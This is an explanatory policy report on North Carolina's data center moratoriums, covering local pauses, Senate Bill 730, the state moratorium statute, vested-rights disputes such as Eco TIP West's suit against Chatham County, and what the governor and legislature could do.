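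Events elsewhere have mostly supported Whitaker's prediction that short pauses need extending. Charlotte planned to spend 75 days studying data centers and another 75 drafting changes to its code. City staff briefed the council on a possible extension on September 14, about three weeks into the drafting period. By then Charlotte had an impact report from the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, but it contained no direct recommendations for the city's rules. During the extension, a task force will finish its recommendations and the city will hire a consultant to help with the policy language. The whole pause could last 497 days, more than three times the original plan.

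Surry County's first estimate was even further off. In June, its commissioners adopted a 60-day pause and expected to review draft rules within about two weeks. They later extended it to two years and required the board to appoint a steering committee, according to WFAE's *Surry County enacts two-year data center development moratorium*. The county attorney suggested that committee members visit a data center and talk to local power providers. Hillsborough lengthened its pause from two months to a year, according to the Town of Hillsborough's *Town Board Meeting Summary* (2026). Both first pauses may have been stopgaps, since state law allows a board to adopt a pause of 60 days or less with shorter public notice.

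Officials tend to use whatever time they have, and an extension is an easy vote when the public supports it, so the extensions don't show that writing rules takes two years. But if Charlotte, with the largest city staff in the state, couldn't finish in 150 days, a rural planning office starting from nothing probably can't finish in six months. A year seems a fair minimum for such a county. Guilford, which has had a draft since July, might finish in six months if residents are willing to work from that draft.

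Small counties have a decent case for pausing for more than a year. More than 30 local governments are now studying much the same noise, water and power questions, most of them without Charlotte's money for consultants. A county whose pause outlasts Charlotte's could use the city's research and adapt its rules. Residents of Cumberland County have asked for a pause of as long as three years, according to CityView (2026). However, the longer a pause lasts, the more it resembles the back-door ban Stevens warned about.

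A county can also write rules without pausing, as Davidson County did in October (Laissle, 2026, *Davidson County adopts stricter data center rules, rejects moratorium*). The risk is that developers can file applications under the old code while the county drafts the new one.

Many of the existing pauses will expire in the first half of 2027, when the new General Assembly will be in session. Chatham County's ends in February, those in Raleigh, Apex and Orange County in April, and those in Durham and Harnett counties in May. Local boards may have to extend their pauses or adopt their own rules before they know whether the state will pass a law that overrides them.

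## The case for building, with or without new rules

Opponents of a pause disagree about what North Carolina should do instead. Some want stricter rules for data centers but would let officials keep approving projects while the rules are being written. Others, mostly business and free-market groups, worry more about driving investment away. Under either approach, Drox Group could keep seeking approval for its data center in Rural Hall, but supporters of stricter rules would make the company meet conditions that mostly don't exist yet.

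The main statewide proposal to regulate data centers without a moratorium is Senate Bill 730, the Ratepayer Protection Act. It began as a bill to count existing nuclear plants and large hydroelectric dams toward the state's clean energy standard, according to the UNC School of Government. In May 2026, Republican Reps. Matthew Winslow, Dean Arp and Kyle Hall proposed replacing that text with data center rules and broader changes to energy policy. Winslow said the new version would encourage "responsible growth while putting North Carolina families first," Carolina Journal reported.

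### What Senate Bill 730 would require

The North Carolina General Assembly's *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) covers data centers with a peak monthly demand of at least 100 MW, whereas House Bill 1189 uses the load a facility is designed for. A data center that hasn't been built has no monthly peak, so a planning office would have to rely on the developer's forecast. The *Ratepayer Protection Act* counts a campus or group of interconnected buildings as one data center, which would make it harder to split up a project to stay under the threshold.

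Before a local government could approve a rezoning, a special use permit or a building permit, the developer would have to study how the data center's sound would affect homes and schools within 500 feet of the property line. Local officials could also require studies of water, air quality, farmland, parks, historic sites, forests and "thermal plumes," the warm air that cooling equipment gives off.

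The bill requires a sound study but sets no noise limit. Local officials would compare the results with their own noise ordinance, and a county without one would have little to compare them with. The 500-foot radius is also less than a thirtieth of the distance in House Bill 1189's noise study. But the siting section doesn't change local zoning powers, so a county could set stricter standards.

The wording appears to let the owner of an approved site expand it by just under 100 MW without a new assessment. For example, a company could win approval for a 90 MW data center, which is below the threshold, and later add another 90 MW.

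The water rules are firmer. The bill would forbid large data centers from using evaporative cooling, which removes heat by letting water evaporate and so needs a continual supply of more. Where water supplies are a concern, the Department of Environmental Quality could also require reclaimed water or closed-loop systems, which recirculate the same water. These rules would apply only to projects that had no local approval or state permit when the rules took effect.

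George reported in *North Carolina House committee advances bill targeting data center impacts* (2026) that Rep. Pricey Harrison, a Democrat, supported closed-loop cooling in committee. But she said she had heard that in other states, water used to cool or descale equipment was getting into groundwater and nearby streams. A closed loop reduces a site's water intake, but the operator still has to dispose of the water when draining the system. The bill leaves disposal to the department's rules.

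Each data center would also need a contract with its electric utility that includes several protections for other customers:

- A minimum bill, meaning an amount the data center must pay even if it uses less power than it asked for.
- A term long enough for the utility to recover the extra cost of serving the data center.
- Credit and termination provisions that protect other customers if the data center defaults or leaves.

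The utility would have to file the contract with the Utilities Commission within 30 days of signing. Either side could mark parts of it confidential, although the Public Staff could still read them. The utility would also use its long-range planning reports to compare the power each data center contracted for with the power it used over the previous three years. That could be the most useful requirement in the bill, because it would help regulators judge whether Duke Energy is building for demand that doesn't materialize.

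Bae (2026) reported in *NC bill would require data centers to pay for grid upgrades* that developers would have to cover the cost of grid expansions, transmission upgrades and new power plants. The bill's text is less strict. The contracts must contain terms "designed to" protect other customers, and must prevent subsidies only "to the maximum extent reasonably feasible." The commission could write further rules, but the bill doesn't require it to approve the contracts. Much would therefore depend on what Duke and the data center agreed to.

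The bill would bar cities and counties from offering economic development incentives to large data centers, so they would have less reason to bid against each other. State tax exemptions would remain, although lawmakers later repealed one in the budget. Rep. Ray Jeffers, a Democrat, asked whether the ban would hinder a deal that Person County was pursuing with Microsoft. The version the House passed exempts projects that already have a local approval or state permit, and it leaves signed incentive agreements in place. The effect on the Microsoft deal would therefore depend on how far along it was when the bill became law.

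The bill would also bar anyone from using eminent domain, the power to take private land for compensation, to obtain a data center site. It would prohibit the governments, citizens and companies of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia from acquiring data centers or the land under them. It makes exceptions for small shareholdings, citizens of those countries who live in the United States, and owners whom federal reviewers have cleared.

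The rest of the bill is mostly about power plants. The Utilities Commission would have to approve a new nuclear plant of at least 1,000 MW before it could let Duke retire its large coal and gas plants. The Department of Environmental Quality would offer faster permit reviews for energy projects, including those that use gas. The North Carolina Collaboratory would hire outside experts to study how the state's goal of carbon neutrality by 2050 affects electric bills and to recommend terms for a large-load tariff.

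| | House Bill 1189 | Senate Bill 730 |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | None for two years | Continue, after a site assessment |
| Noise | Researchers study it within three miles of data centers | Developer studies it within 500 feet of the property line |
| Statewide study due | December 1, 2027, during the pause | May 1, 2027, while approvals continue |
| Local incentives | Data centers report them to keep state tax exemptions | Banned for new projects |

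### Why the bill stalled

Before the House voted, Speaker Destin Hall negotiated with Harrison and Rep. Maria Cervania, another Democrat. Their talks produced an amendment that defined data centers more clearly and set water standards, according to the Sierra Club's *Letter from Jones Street* (2026). Harrison had helped file the moratorium bill, so even a supporter of a pause evidently thought the rules were worth improving.

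The House passed the bill 69 to 44 on June 3, as ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reported. The Senate Rules Committee still hasn't acted on it, and Carolina Journal gave no reason for the delay. One likely obstacle is that the Senate had passed a bill about clean energy credits, and the House turned it into a much longer one about data centers, nuclear power and permits. Senators would have to accept all of it or negotiate a new version with the House.

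The combination also lost the bill support among environmental groups. The Sierra Club welcomed the data center rules but not the energy changes. Inside Climate News' *A New N.C. Ratepayer Bill Puts the Brakes on Data Centers* described the bill as joining two opposing ideas, restraining data centers while freeing Duke from limits on fossil fuels. CleanAIRE NC's *Senate Bill 730 Could Raise Costs for Customers and Weaken Oversight* (2026) called the data center rules "minor" and criticized the bill for leaving out a moratorium, keeping state tax breaks and failing to protect residential customers.

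The text of the bill supports some of these objections more than others. CleanAIRE NC was right about the tax breaks and the moratorium, but it overstated its point about residential customers, since the contracts would give them some protection. The Center for Progressive Reform was right that most of the local water studies would be optional, but the ban on evaporative cooling would be mandatory. The center also objected to 15-year contracts and to an undefined exception for "de minimis" water withdrawals. Neither is in the version the House passed, so the group may have been using an earlier draft.

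The center's other objection is more about values. It wrote that communities are asking for "no harm," not just "less harm." Better-written rules can't satisfy people who don't want a large data center at all.

The strongest criticism of regulating without a pause is that the state may never adopt the rules. The bill set deadlines of September 1, 2026, for the state's water standards and November 1 for a utility study contract. Both deadlines have passed, and the bill, like House Bill 1189, will expire at the end of the year. Meanwhile, officials can keep approving projects without most of the intended rules.

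### What the governor and attorney general want

Governor Josh Stein and Attorney General Jeff Jackson, both Democrats, have called for binding electricity prices that make data centers pay their own costs. On July 23, Duke Energy signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary federal commitment that President Donald Trump had expanded to include more companies. The signers promised that households and small businesses would not pay for data centers' growing electricity costs.

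Stein responded that Duke and the Utilities Commission must create a "legally binding large-load tariff" that charges data centers "their full freight," as McLaughlin reported in *NC leaders push Duke Energy to make federal data center pledge legally* (2026). Jackson said, "a promise in Washington doesn't lower a power bill in North Carolina."

A tariff would be more public and more uniform than the contracts in Senate Bill 730. The commission approves a tariff after a case in which the Public Staff, the attorney general and others can object, and its published terms then apply to every customer of that kind. Under the bill, each data center would negotiate its own contract, and the public might see only part of it.

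Duke says it agrees that data centers should pay their own costs. Spokesperson Jeff Brooks pointed to the company's new Customer Protection Plus framework, which calls for data centers to make long-term commitments, pay to connect to the grid and provide financial protection against canceled projects. The disagreement is about enforcement, because Duke can change its own framework but needs the commission's permission to change a tariff. Talks over such a tariff led to a settlement in October.

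The Data Center Coalition, the industry's national trade group, also says its members should pay the full cost of their service. But it opposed an Ohio tariff that applied only to data centers, so it may still oppose specific terms for charging them.

The Center for Progressive Reform replies to the tariff argument that the public will be responsible for data centers' costs until a mechanism is in place to protect it. Regulators can test this claim by checking what Duke has already committed to build and who will pay for it. If most of the spending is still to come, a tariff adopted soon could protect customers without a moratorium. But even a perfect tariff would not address the noise from data centers or how close they are to homes.

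### Davidson County chooses rules

Davidson County, south of Winston-Salem, came close to adopting a pause first. In July its commissioners told staff to draft a six-month moratorium, as Laissle reported in *Mount Airy joins growing list of communities pausing data center development* (2026). Commissioner Matt Mizell didn't know of anyone planning a data center there but argued that "the time to pass a moratorium is not when there is one in progress."

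The board planned a hearing for August 24. The commissioners were still split in late September, according to *Davidson commissioners remain divided on data centers, but will revisit potential moratorium* (Ford, 2026). They adopted stricter data center rules and rejected a moratorium in October, after hours of debate and what Laissle described as a heated public comment period.

Mizell's reasoning supports adopting rules early about as well as it supports pausing early. A pause adds little when no developer is about to apply, because the county can finish its rules before anyone files under the old ones. A county that expects an application soon has a better reason to pause. Once Davidson had adopted its rules, a moratorium would have made sense mainly if commissioners expected to rewrite them soon or wanted to keep data centers out.

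Other local governments have made similar choices. Sanford and Lee County, southwest of Raleigh, updated their rules and warned in a public notice that a moratorium would create a "legal quagmire," WFAE reported. Randolph County's commissioners voted unanimously for new restrictions in August after a nearly three-hour hearing. The restrictions probably fell short of what most residents at the packed courthouse wanted. Most of them opposed any data centers in the county, according to Randolph Hub's *Randolph County Commissioners Adopt Data Center Restrictions After Packed, Hours-Long Public Hearing* (2026).

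### "It gets built somewhere else"

People who want to build without delay argue that a pause would cost North Carolina investment without preventing data centers. Republican Reps. David Willis and Jeff McNeely made this case in an April opinion piece in the News & Observer. "If we don't build this infrastructure here, it gets built somewhere else," they wrote, warning that the state would lose jobs and tax revenue to Virginia or Georgia. They left room for some rules, saying that residents' questions about energy, water and noise deserve answers and that the state should find a way to "say yes responsibly."

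Rania Masri of NCEJN rejects the idea that AI data centers are inevitable. In June she said that the spread of local moratoriums nationwide "proves otherwise," Carolina Journal reported. The moratoriums show that communities can refuse data centers, but not that companies will build fewer of them overall. Masri also objects to communities sacrificing their water, land and health for "Big Tech's greed." That objection is about fairness, so it would hold even if every rejected project moved to another state.

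Willis and McNeely's argument leaves out that if a data center goes to Virginia, much of its noise, water use and demand for power goes there too. Whether North Carolina loses depends on whether the jobs and taxes are worth more than those burdens, which a study would try to determine. Competing states may not stay open to developers, either. Virginia has had its own moratorium bill, and the more states that adopt a pause, the fewer places developers can go. How often pauses deter or move projects is a separate question.

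### What investors want

Gary Salamido, president of the state's main business group, the North Carolina Chamber, argues that a moratorium can do harm even if it blocks no projects. "Capital flows where it is wanted and stays where it's welcome," he told Carolina Journal. Companies that plan to use a site for decades want to know in advance how the approval process will work, and Salamido thinks North Carolina's reputation for predictability is one of its strengths. Jon Sanders of the John Locke Foundation agrees that local pauses add uncertainty to an already difficult process.

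Some of the evidence supports them. A developer who planned around the original end date of Charlotte's or Surry County's pause would have been badly wrong.

The evidence for a broader loss of confidence is weaker. In Charlotte, Rob Nanfelt, who represents the real estate industry, told The Charlotte Ledger that the city council's recent direction seemed "very anti-business." His examples included two April rezonings with affordable or workforce housing that faced motions to deny, but the council approved both.

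Local officials who support pauses reply that clear rules help developers too. Commissioner Chad Hutchens said Mount Airy's 60-day pause was "not anti-business" because it would also be better for whoever wanted to build there later. Evidence on whether towns finish their rules on time and whether developers come back could settle this question. Masri's reply is based on values. She supports "saying no to extractive industries," and someone who holds that view may see discouraged investors as a success.

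Salamido's complaint about a "patchwork of regulations" doesn't clearly support his side. A single statewide pause with a fixed end date would be more predictable than 30 local ones, although it would block more projects. Senate Bill 730 would leave most of the patchwork in place because it preserves local zoning powers. To give the Chamber uniform rules, the legislature would have to override local governments, and many legislators' constituents have been filling county hearings to ask for more local control.

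### National security

Willis and McNeely also argue that the United States should keep its data at home. They asked whether people want data from their phones, doorbells and children's school accounts "stored in China." The concern is reasonable, but it is a weak argument against a pause in one state. The lawmakers named both "maybe Virginia" and "maybe overseas" as alternatives, and data stored in Virginia would still be under American law.

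The argument is stronger against the nationwide moratorium that NCEJN and other groups asked Congress for. If every state stopped approving large data centers, companies that needed more computing would have to look abroad or wait. Even then, they could choose Canada or Europe over China.

Masri's statement about sacrifice is the closest the advocates come to a reply. It expresses a value judgment that rural communities shouldn't have to bear the burdens of a national goal that mostly benefits large companies, and it doesn't dispute the security claim. People who accept that claim could still agree with her that those communities deserve better compensation.

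The foreign ownership ban in Senate Bill 730 addresses a different risk. It would keep hostile governments from controlling data centers in North Carolina, but it would not bring more data into the state.

### Let them supply their own power

Sanders offers the most specific alternative to a pause. He wants lawmakers to let large electricity users "build, bring, or buy their own power," so that the companies, rather than poor families, carry the financial risk. The federal pledge that Duke signed uses almost the same phrase. A data center company might build a plant on its own land or pay for new generation elsewhere. If the company later shut down, its investors would have to pay for the unused plant instead of Duke's other customers.

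This would address the advocates' complaint about bills more directly than a minimum bill would, because Duke would have less to build. But it would require significant changes in North Carolina, where state law gives utilities exclusive service territories and a company generally can't buy electricity directly from an independent plant. Senate Bill 730 would have set up a study of whether to require large customers to generate some of their own power, which goes further than allowing them to.

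Advocates can reply that data centers run around the clock, so a company that wanted its own power supply within a few years would probably choose gas. The Center for Progressive Reform already blames data center growth for new gas plants, and a private gas plant would affect the air and the climate in much the same way as one of Duke's. Weighing those effects against cheaper bills is partly a matter of values. Sanders is mainly concerned with affordable, reliable power for households and small businesses, while the center also wants the state to keep its carbon goals. A private plant could be worse for people living beside the site, because the turbines would be next to the data center.

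## Who can order a pause, and which projects it would stop

North Carolina's cities and counties have explicit legal power to pause development, but only under certain conditions, and they can't stop projects that are already far along. The legislature could go much further. The governor could stop the state from recruiting data centers but probably couldn't freeze construction by himself.

### What the moratorium law requires

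The North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 160D-107. Moratoria* lets a local government suspend "any development approval required by law." David Owens, who teaches land use law at the UNC School of Government, gives zoning permits, subdivision plats and building permits as examples. The main exception, which doesn't cover data centers, is that a city can't pause development in order to write new rules for homes.

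The statute sets no maximum length for a pause. The length must be "reasonable" in light of the problem that prompted the pause, and it can't exceed the time the local government needs to deal with that problem. Guilford County could therefore give its residents a longer pause only if it needed the extra time for that work.

Before ordering a pause of 60 days or less, a board must hold a hearing and publish notice of it at least seven days ahead. A longer pause requires two notices in separate weeks, the first 10 to 25 days before the hearing. A board can skip these steps only if there is an imminent and substantial threat to public health or safety, which would be hard to argue for a data center that hasn't been built.

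The ordinance itself must include four written statements:

- The problem that makes a pause necessary, the alternatives the board considered, and why they weren't good enough.
- The approvals the pause covers, and how stopping them will help.
- An end date, and why the pause needs to last that long.
- What the local government will do during the pause, with a schedule.

Anyone harmed by a pause can ask a judge to block it. Courts must give the case priority, and the local government has to prove that it followed the required procedures. A board that copies another county's ordinance without doing its own analysis may struggle to prove this.

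To extend a pause, the board must have taken all the "reasonable and feasible steps" it promised, and it must point to new facts or conditions that justify more time. According to *North Carolina Moratoria*, an online inventory, Buncombe County adopted a one-year pause on cryptocurrency mining in May 2023 and later extended it under this test to April 30, 2025. Charlotte's recent extension has to meet the same test. The impact report the city received during the first 150 days of its pause could count as a new fact, but being behind schedule probably wouldn't be enough.

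Developers can also argue that a pause takes their property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. A 2002 Supreme Court ruling made that argument hard to win. The case concerned two moratoriums that together blocked building near Lake Tahoe for 32 months. The court refused to treat every moratorium as a taking and found the delay justified, but it suggested that pauses of more than a year deserve special skepticism.

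Northampton County's pause also lasts 32 months, but the county is writing rules for only one industry, while the Lake Tahoe planners were writing a complex plan for land in two states. The Tahoe case would help the county defend against a takings claim, but it wouldn't show that the pause meets North Carolina's test of reasonable length. In a 2008 School of Government survey of local governments, the typical moratorium lasted six months.

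### Gates County's ordinance, tested

In early 2026, Gates County, on the Virginia border, was among the first in the state to pause data centers. The county's measure, *An Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium on Development Approvals*, is a good example because it is short and follows the statute closely.

| Requirement | What the ordinance contains | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Electricity and water use, noise, pollution, and conflicts with farmland, none of which the current rules address well | Yes |
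| Alternatives | Existing permits or quick zoning amendments, which would lack noise limits, setbacks and utility standards | Yes |
| Approvals covered | Special use permits, rezonings, most building permits and any other required approval | Yes |
| End date and reason for the length | One year, with blanks for the dates and one sentence asserting that the length is necessary | Only with the dates filled in |
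| Schedule | Study in months 1–4, drafting in months 4–6, workshops and review in months 6–10, recommendation and hearings in months 10–12 | Yes |
| Exempt projects | Developments that already have a valid approval | Not completely |

The schedule is the main justification for the one-year length, since the sentence about necessity gives no reasons. If the county asked for an extension, a judge could also check its progress against the schedule. A county that hadn't produced a draft by the sixth month would have trouble claiming that it had taken every feasible step.

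The weakest part of the ordinance is its list of exempt projects. The list covers developments that have received an approval, but the statute also protects some developers who have only applied for one. If the county accepted a complete application for a special use permit before calling its hearing, it would have to keep processing that application, even though the ordinance appears to forbid this.

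The last two months also look tight, because the planning board must make its recommendation, the county must advertise a hearing, and the commissioners must vote in that time. If the commissioners sent the draft back for changes, they would probably need an extension.

### Which projects a pause can't stop

A vested right is a developer's legal right to finish a project under the rules in force when it was approved or applied for. The statute protects several kinds of projects from a local pause. The UNC School of Government's *Hit the Pause Button*, a guide by Adam Lovelady, explains them in plain terms:

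- Projects with a valid building permit.
- Projects whose special use permit application the local government has accepted as complete.
- Projects with an approved site-specific vesting plan, a detailed plan that locks in the current rules for a period.
- Projects whose developers have spent substantial sums in good faith, relying on a valid approval.
- Subdivision plats that the local government accepted for review before it called the hearing on the pause.

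Other developers get weaker protection under a rule called permit choice. If a developer files a complete application before the pause takes effect, the county can stop processing it. When the pause ends, the developer can choose between the old rules and those the county wrote during the pause, so the pause may only delay the project.

This gives developers a reason to hurry. A county must advertise a long pause at least 10 days before the hearing, so a developer who sees the notice can try to file in time. But the application must be complete, which takes a lot of engineering work for a hyperscale data center.

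The spending exemption is the hardest to apply, and it has already come up under Chatham County's pause. Eco TIP West, a land development company, wants to build a data center at Moncure, partly for cryptocurrency mining. At about 750 MW, it would be three times the size of the Rural Hall proposal. In October 2025 the company asked the county for a letter confirming that its industrial zoning allowed the project. The company's lawyer warned that the project would lose its place in Duke Energy's queue for power if the letter didn't arrive by 5:30 that afternoon. The county issued a letter the same day and confirmed the next day that the use was allowed by right, because public water and sewer were available.

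Commissioners adopted a one-year moratorium in February 2026, and the company sued in April. Eco TIP West LLC's *Complaint* (2026) argues that the project is exempt because the letter counted as a development permit and the company had spent more than $11 million relying on this and other approvals. It also calls the moratorium rushed and invalid, and asks for damages and attorney's fees. The company says it had been spending money for at least four years, so it probably spent much of the $11 million before the letter. Its spending claim must therefore depend partly on earlier permits.

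A state judge later exempted the developer, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. Unless a higher court reverses that ruling, Chatham's pause won't stop the 750 MW project. Other counties should be careful about routine zoning letters, because a developer may use one to claim an exemption.

Yadkin County's pause also didn't affect two projects in Yadkinville, the county seat. County pauses generally don't apply inside town limits or to approved projects, and either exception could explain this.

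### Bans and the down-zoning law

A moratorium is easier to defend than a ban. On November 16, commissioners in Pasquotank County, in the state's northeast, approved a new development ordinance that prohibits data centers, then adopted a moratorium of up to a year because staff doubted that the prohibition would survive in court. County Manager Sparty Hammett called the ban "the most politically appealing" option but not the one that best protected the county (Layton, 2026, *Pasquotank Commissioners adopt 12-month data center moratorium*).

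Hammett relied on advice from Lovelady, who answered "likely no" when asked whether counties can ban data centers. State law lets local governments decide where and how development happens, but it probably doesn't let them ban a whole category of it. An indefinite ban might also violate constitutional protections for property owners.

The law against down-zoning, which legislators put in a hurricane relief bill in 2024 (Axios, 2026), creates a second problem. If a county already allows data centers on its industrial land, it may need the landowners' consent to remove them from the permitted uses after a year of study, however bad the findings are.

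A county has to justify a pause by the rules it plans to write, so it can't easily defend one whose main purpose is to write rules that state law forbids. A pause to write noise limits, setbacks, stormwater controls and similar standards would be safer, though even these could raise questions if they were so strict that nobody could build. Eco TIP West argued that the moratorium itself was an illegal down-zoning. If courts accepted that argument, a county would need landowners' consent before pausing anything on their land, and the moratorium statute would be almost useless for this purpose.

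### Four local cases

**Rural Hall** couldn't have adopted a pause. At a town hall in April, residents asked Mayor Terry Bennett why the town hadn't paused projects as other communities had. He said it had no legal authority to do so because it had no zoning ordinance of its own, WFAE reported. Forsyth County makes the town's zoning decisions.

The town publicly opposed Project Iron Spur, and the county planning board recommended against it. In late July the county commissioners refused to rezone the roughly 129-acre site after receiving more than 400 emails and hearing from dozens of speakers, according to WFAE's *Forsyth Commission votes down Rural Hall data center proposal* (2026). Residents had stopped the project, at least for now, without a moratorium or any zoning power. Commissioner Gray Wilson said he didn't think the board should "cram it down everybody's throat," but commissioners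 added that they weren't opposed to data centers in general.

**Forsyth County** then had to decide what to do about land where data centers don't need a rezoning. County staff said that data centers are already allowed by right in many nonresidential districts and that the down-zoning law limits new restrictions (Montgomery, 2026, *After rejecting one data center, Forsyth County confronts a harder question*). A pause would have been most useful on that land, but the proposal failed in the week of October 1, after the county attorney raised the possibility of legal challenges, Laissle reported.

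The attorney's caution was reasonable. Owners of land where data centers are allowed by right have more to lose from a pause than someone who needs the board's approval to build. Still, the state explicitly authorizes moratoriums, and dozens of local governments have adopted them. Forsyth could have reduced its legal risk by limiting the pause to large sites, listing the exempt projects carefully and planning only for standards it could lawfully adopt. It couldn't have eliminated the risk, and a board that isn't sure it wants a pause may not think one is worth risking a lawsuit.

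In January, **Stokes County** commissioners overruled their planning board and voted 3–2 to rezone 1,844 acres near Walnut Cove for Project Delta, a hyperscale data center. More than a dozen property owners and two environmental groups sued over the rezoning, according to Inside Climate News' *In N.C., Stokes County Approves a Data Center Rezoning*. NCLCV's *Have Data Centers Hit a Tipping Point in NC?* reports their claims that the county hadn't given proper public notice, hadn't seriously studied the effects and had relied on inflated tax revenue estimates.

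The county voided the rezoning because of the notice failure. The original decision had also opened more than a dozen other sites around the county to data centers, according to Development Docket (2026), a local news digest. The lawsuit succeeded on notice, which left its other claims unsettled and didn't stop the county from trying again.

Residents used the extra time to seek a pause. On July 9 the planning board voted 6–1 to recommend a six-month pause. The Southern Coalition for Social Justice (2026), one of the groups representing the plaintiffs, said it would probably affect Project Delta. Commissioners rejected the recommendation four days later, WHQR reported. By July 22 the developer had submitted a new rezoning application (Diaz, 2026).

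Commissioners approved the rezoning again, and environmental advocates filed another suit, Laissle (2026) reported on November 13 in *Stokes County faces new lawsuit over massive data center project*. This time the advocates claim that commissioners didn't thoroughly review the research before voting. That will probably be harder to prove than a missing newspaper notice, because courts usually defer to elected boards on rezoning.

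The notice mistake delayed Project Delta by at least six months, about as long as the pause commissioners rejected. The same public notice rules apply to any moratorium longer than 60 days, so a county that rushes to pause development can make the same mistake.

**Durham County** adopted its pause by a 4–1 vote on August 24. The board kept the exception for buildings of up to 100,000 square feet at the request of the Research Triangle Foundation, which spoke for the 400 companies in Research Triangle Park and asked the board to "pass the moratorium as written," according to the Haw River Assembly's *Durham County Passes Data Center Moratorium, Keeps the 100,000 Square Foot Exemption*. The foundation's concern makes sense if some of those companies run computer rooms for their own research, but a threshold in megawatts could also have exempted those rooms without exempting a compact AI data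 center.

Setting the limit by floor area could also matter legally, because the county must explain how its pause addresses the problems it has identified. If those problems are water and electricity use, a limit on square footage is harder to explain than a limit on water or electricity. WFAE's *Durham County joins a growing list of areas* (2026) reported that the city of Durham has its own pause until May 2027, so the county's exception matters mostly outside the city limits.

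### What only the legislature can do

The General Assembly could pass a law pausing state and local permits in all 100 counties and every town. Because this would be a new law, legislators wouldn't have to follow the notice, schedule and renewal rules they set for counties.

A statewide pause would still have to comply with the state and federal constitutions. A developer who has started building under valid permits would have a strong claim against a law that stopped the work. The pause would therefore most affect projects that haven't received their approvals, and it might have little effect on Eco TIP West's project in Chatham County if the courts continue to recognize the company's rights.

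The legislature could also help counties without a pause by exempting data centers from the down-zoning law, so that a county could remove them from its list of allowed industrial uses. For a county like Forsyth, that might be more useful than a two-year pause, because the county could act on what it learned. Landowners would object that they had bought industrial property expecting to use it.

But legislators could just as easily take away local power to pause data centers, because North Carolina's local governments have only the powers the state gives them. The moratorium statute already bars them from using a pause to write new housing rules or applying one to certain small wireless equipment, and legislators could add data centers to those exceptions with one sentence. Hammett warned Pasquotank's commissioners that the legislature has "routinely limited" local control over development.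 He named two bills, Senate Bill 730 and House Bill 1063, that would set state standards and approval processes for data centers.

If the groups calling for a statewide pause persuade lawmakers that data centers need a statewide policy, they may get one that protects the industry from local pauses. The House version of Senate Bill 730 left local zoning alone, which is some evidence that lawmakers would not override local rules. But the Chamber's complaint about a patchwork of local rules could become an argument for overriding them.

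In Texas, when Hood County commissioners debated a pause, state Sen. Paul Bettencourt wrote to the attorney general that counties had no power to adopt one, The Texas Tribune reported. Hill County adopted one anyway, then rescinded it two weeks later after a developer sued for $100 million, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The county replaced it with a checklist for developers. North Carolina counties are in a better position because a statute clearly gives them the power to adopt a pause. The Texas cases therefore mainly show how expensive a lawsuit can look to a small county, rather than how a North Carolina court would rule.

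In Tennessee, a federal judge dismissed a developer's challenge to a moratorium, partly because the company was inconsistent about which property right it was claiming, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The company can try again. Eco TIP West had an easier argument because it owned the land and had a letter from the county.

### Could Governor Stein order a freeze?

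NC WARN and the speakers in Pittsboro want Governor Stein to freeze data center development, but he almost certainly can't use an executive order to stop local governments from approving data centers. The moratorium statute gives local governments the power to pause approvals and doesn't mention the governor.

The governor has more influence over state agencies, but they also have to follow the law. The Department of Environmental Quality can deny an air permit if a project would break pollution rules, but not just because he wants a two-year pause. An applicant could challenge a denial made for that reason. The Utilities Commission decides its cases independently of the governor. State tax exemptions are in statute, so only the legislature can repeal them.

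Declaring an emergency would give the governor broader powers for a short time. The legislature limited these powers after governors used emergency orders for long periods during the COVID-19 pandemic. A statewide declaration now expires after 30 days unless the Council of State, a group of ten elected officials that includes the governor, agrees to continue it. Even then, it expires after 60 days unless lawmakers extend it. The law was also written for hurricanes, riots and epidemics, so it is a poor fit for a fast-growing industry.

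Stein can tell the Department of Commerce to stop recruiting data centers, order agencies to study them, publish more of what the state knows and push for a bill. He can also veto a bill that overrides local pauses, and lawmakers would need three-fifths of the votes in both chambers to pass it over his veto. None of these powers lets him impose the two-year freeze that NC WARN's petition demands.

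### Prospects for 2027

Voters elected all 170 members of the General Assembly on November 3, and the new legislature convenes in January. If every member voted, a new bill for a pause would need 61 votes in the House, where House Bill 1189 had 15 sponsors, and 26 in the Senate. It would also need the governor's signature.

House Bill 1189 never got a vote, so there is no good basis for estimating a moratorium's chances of passing. The nearest comparison is Senate Bill 730, which passed the House with 69 votes and then stalled. It suggests that a bill setting rules has a better chance than one stopping approvals, whichever members return. Many representatives who voted for water limits and sound studies might not vote for a moratorium.

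Pressure from local governments may help the call for a statewide pause. Boards whose own pauses expire in the spring will want to know what the state plans to do, and commissioners from both parties can tell their legislators that local governments need clearer powers. But commissioners may ask for those powers instead of a statewide pause. A compromise could include rules for large sites, an exception to the down-zoning law and a shorter pause while agencies put the rules into effect.

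Maine's bill was vetoed because it lacked an exception for one project. A North Carolina bill that clearly listed exempt projects, as the local statute does, would be less likely to fail for that reason. It would also stop fewer projects, which might disappoint the people who asked for it.

### Do pauses move projects or stop them?

People on both sides of the debate say pauses push data centers elsewhere. That is plausible, but neither side has offered good evidence of how often it happens.

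In the North Carolina cases, developers have mostly stayed at their chosen sites. Project Delta's developer lost its rezoning and applied again for the same site, and Eco TIP West sued Chatham County. Developers in Texas and Tennessee also went to court. A company that has secured land, water and a place in the utility's queue has good reasons to fight, because moving would mean starting over.

These cases are a biased sample, however, because reporters notice lawsuits but may never hear about a developer who was comparing five counties and dropped the one that adopted a pause. According to NCLCV, public opposition led one developer to withdraw a proposal in Apex before the town adopted its pause. This shows that opposition can end a proposal in one town, but not whether the company built the data center elsewhere.

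A pause may also matter less if a project is already waiting for electricity. Eco TIP West expected power from Duke between 2028 and 2030, so a pause ending in February 2027 might have overlapped with that wait. But the company nearly lost its place in the queue over one missing letter, and a county that refuses to issue such letters during a pause could set a project back by much more than a year.

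Other states don't yet offer a good test of a statewide pause. Maine's never took effect, and New York's began only this summer. Local pauses are more common. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* cites a tracker that lists at least one hundred nationwide, but most are also recent. DeKalb County, Georgia, adopted a 100-day pause in July 2025, according to *Moratorium Nation* (2026). Montgomery County, Maryland, approved an 18-month pause only this summer, S&P Global reported.

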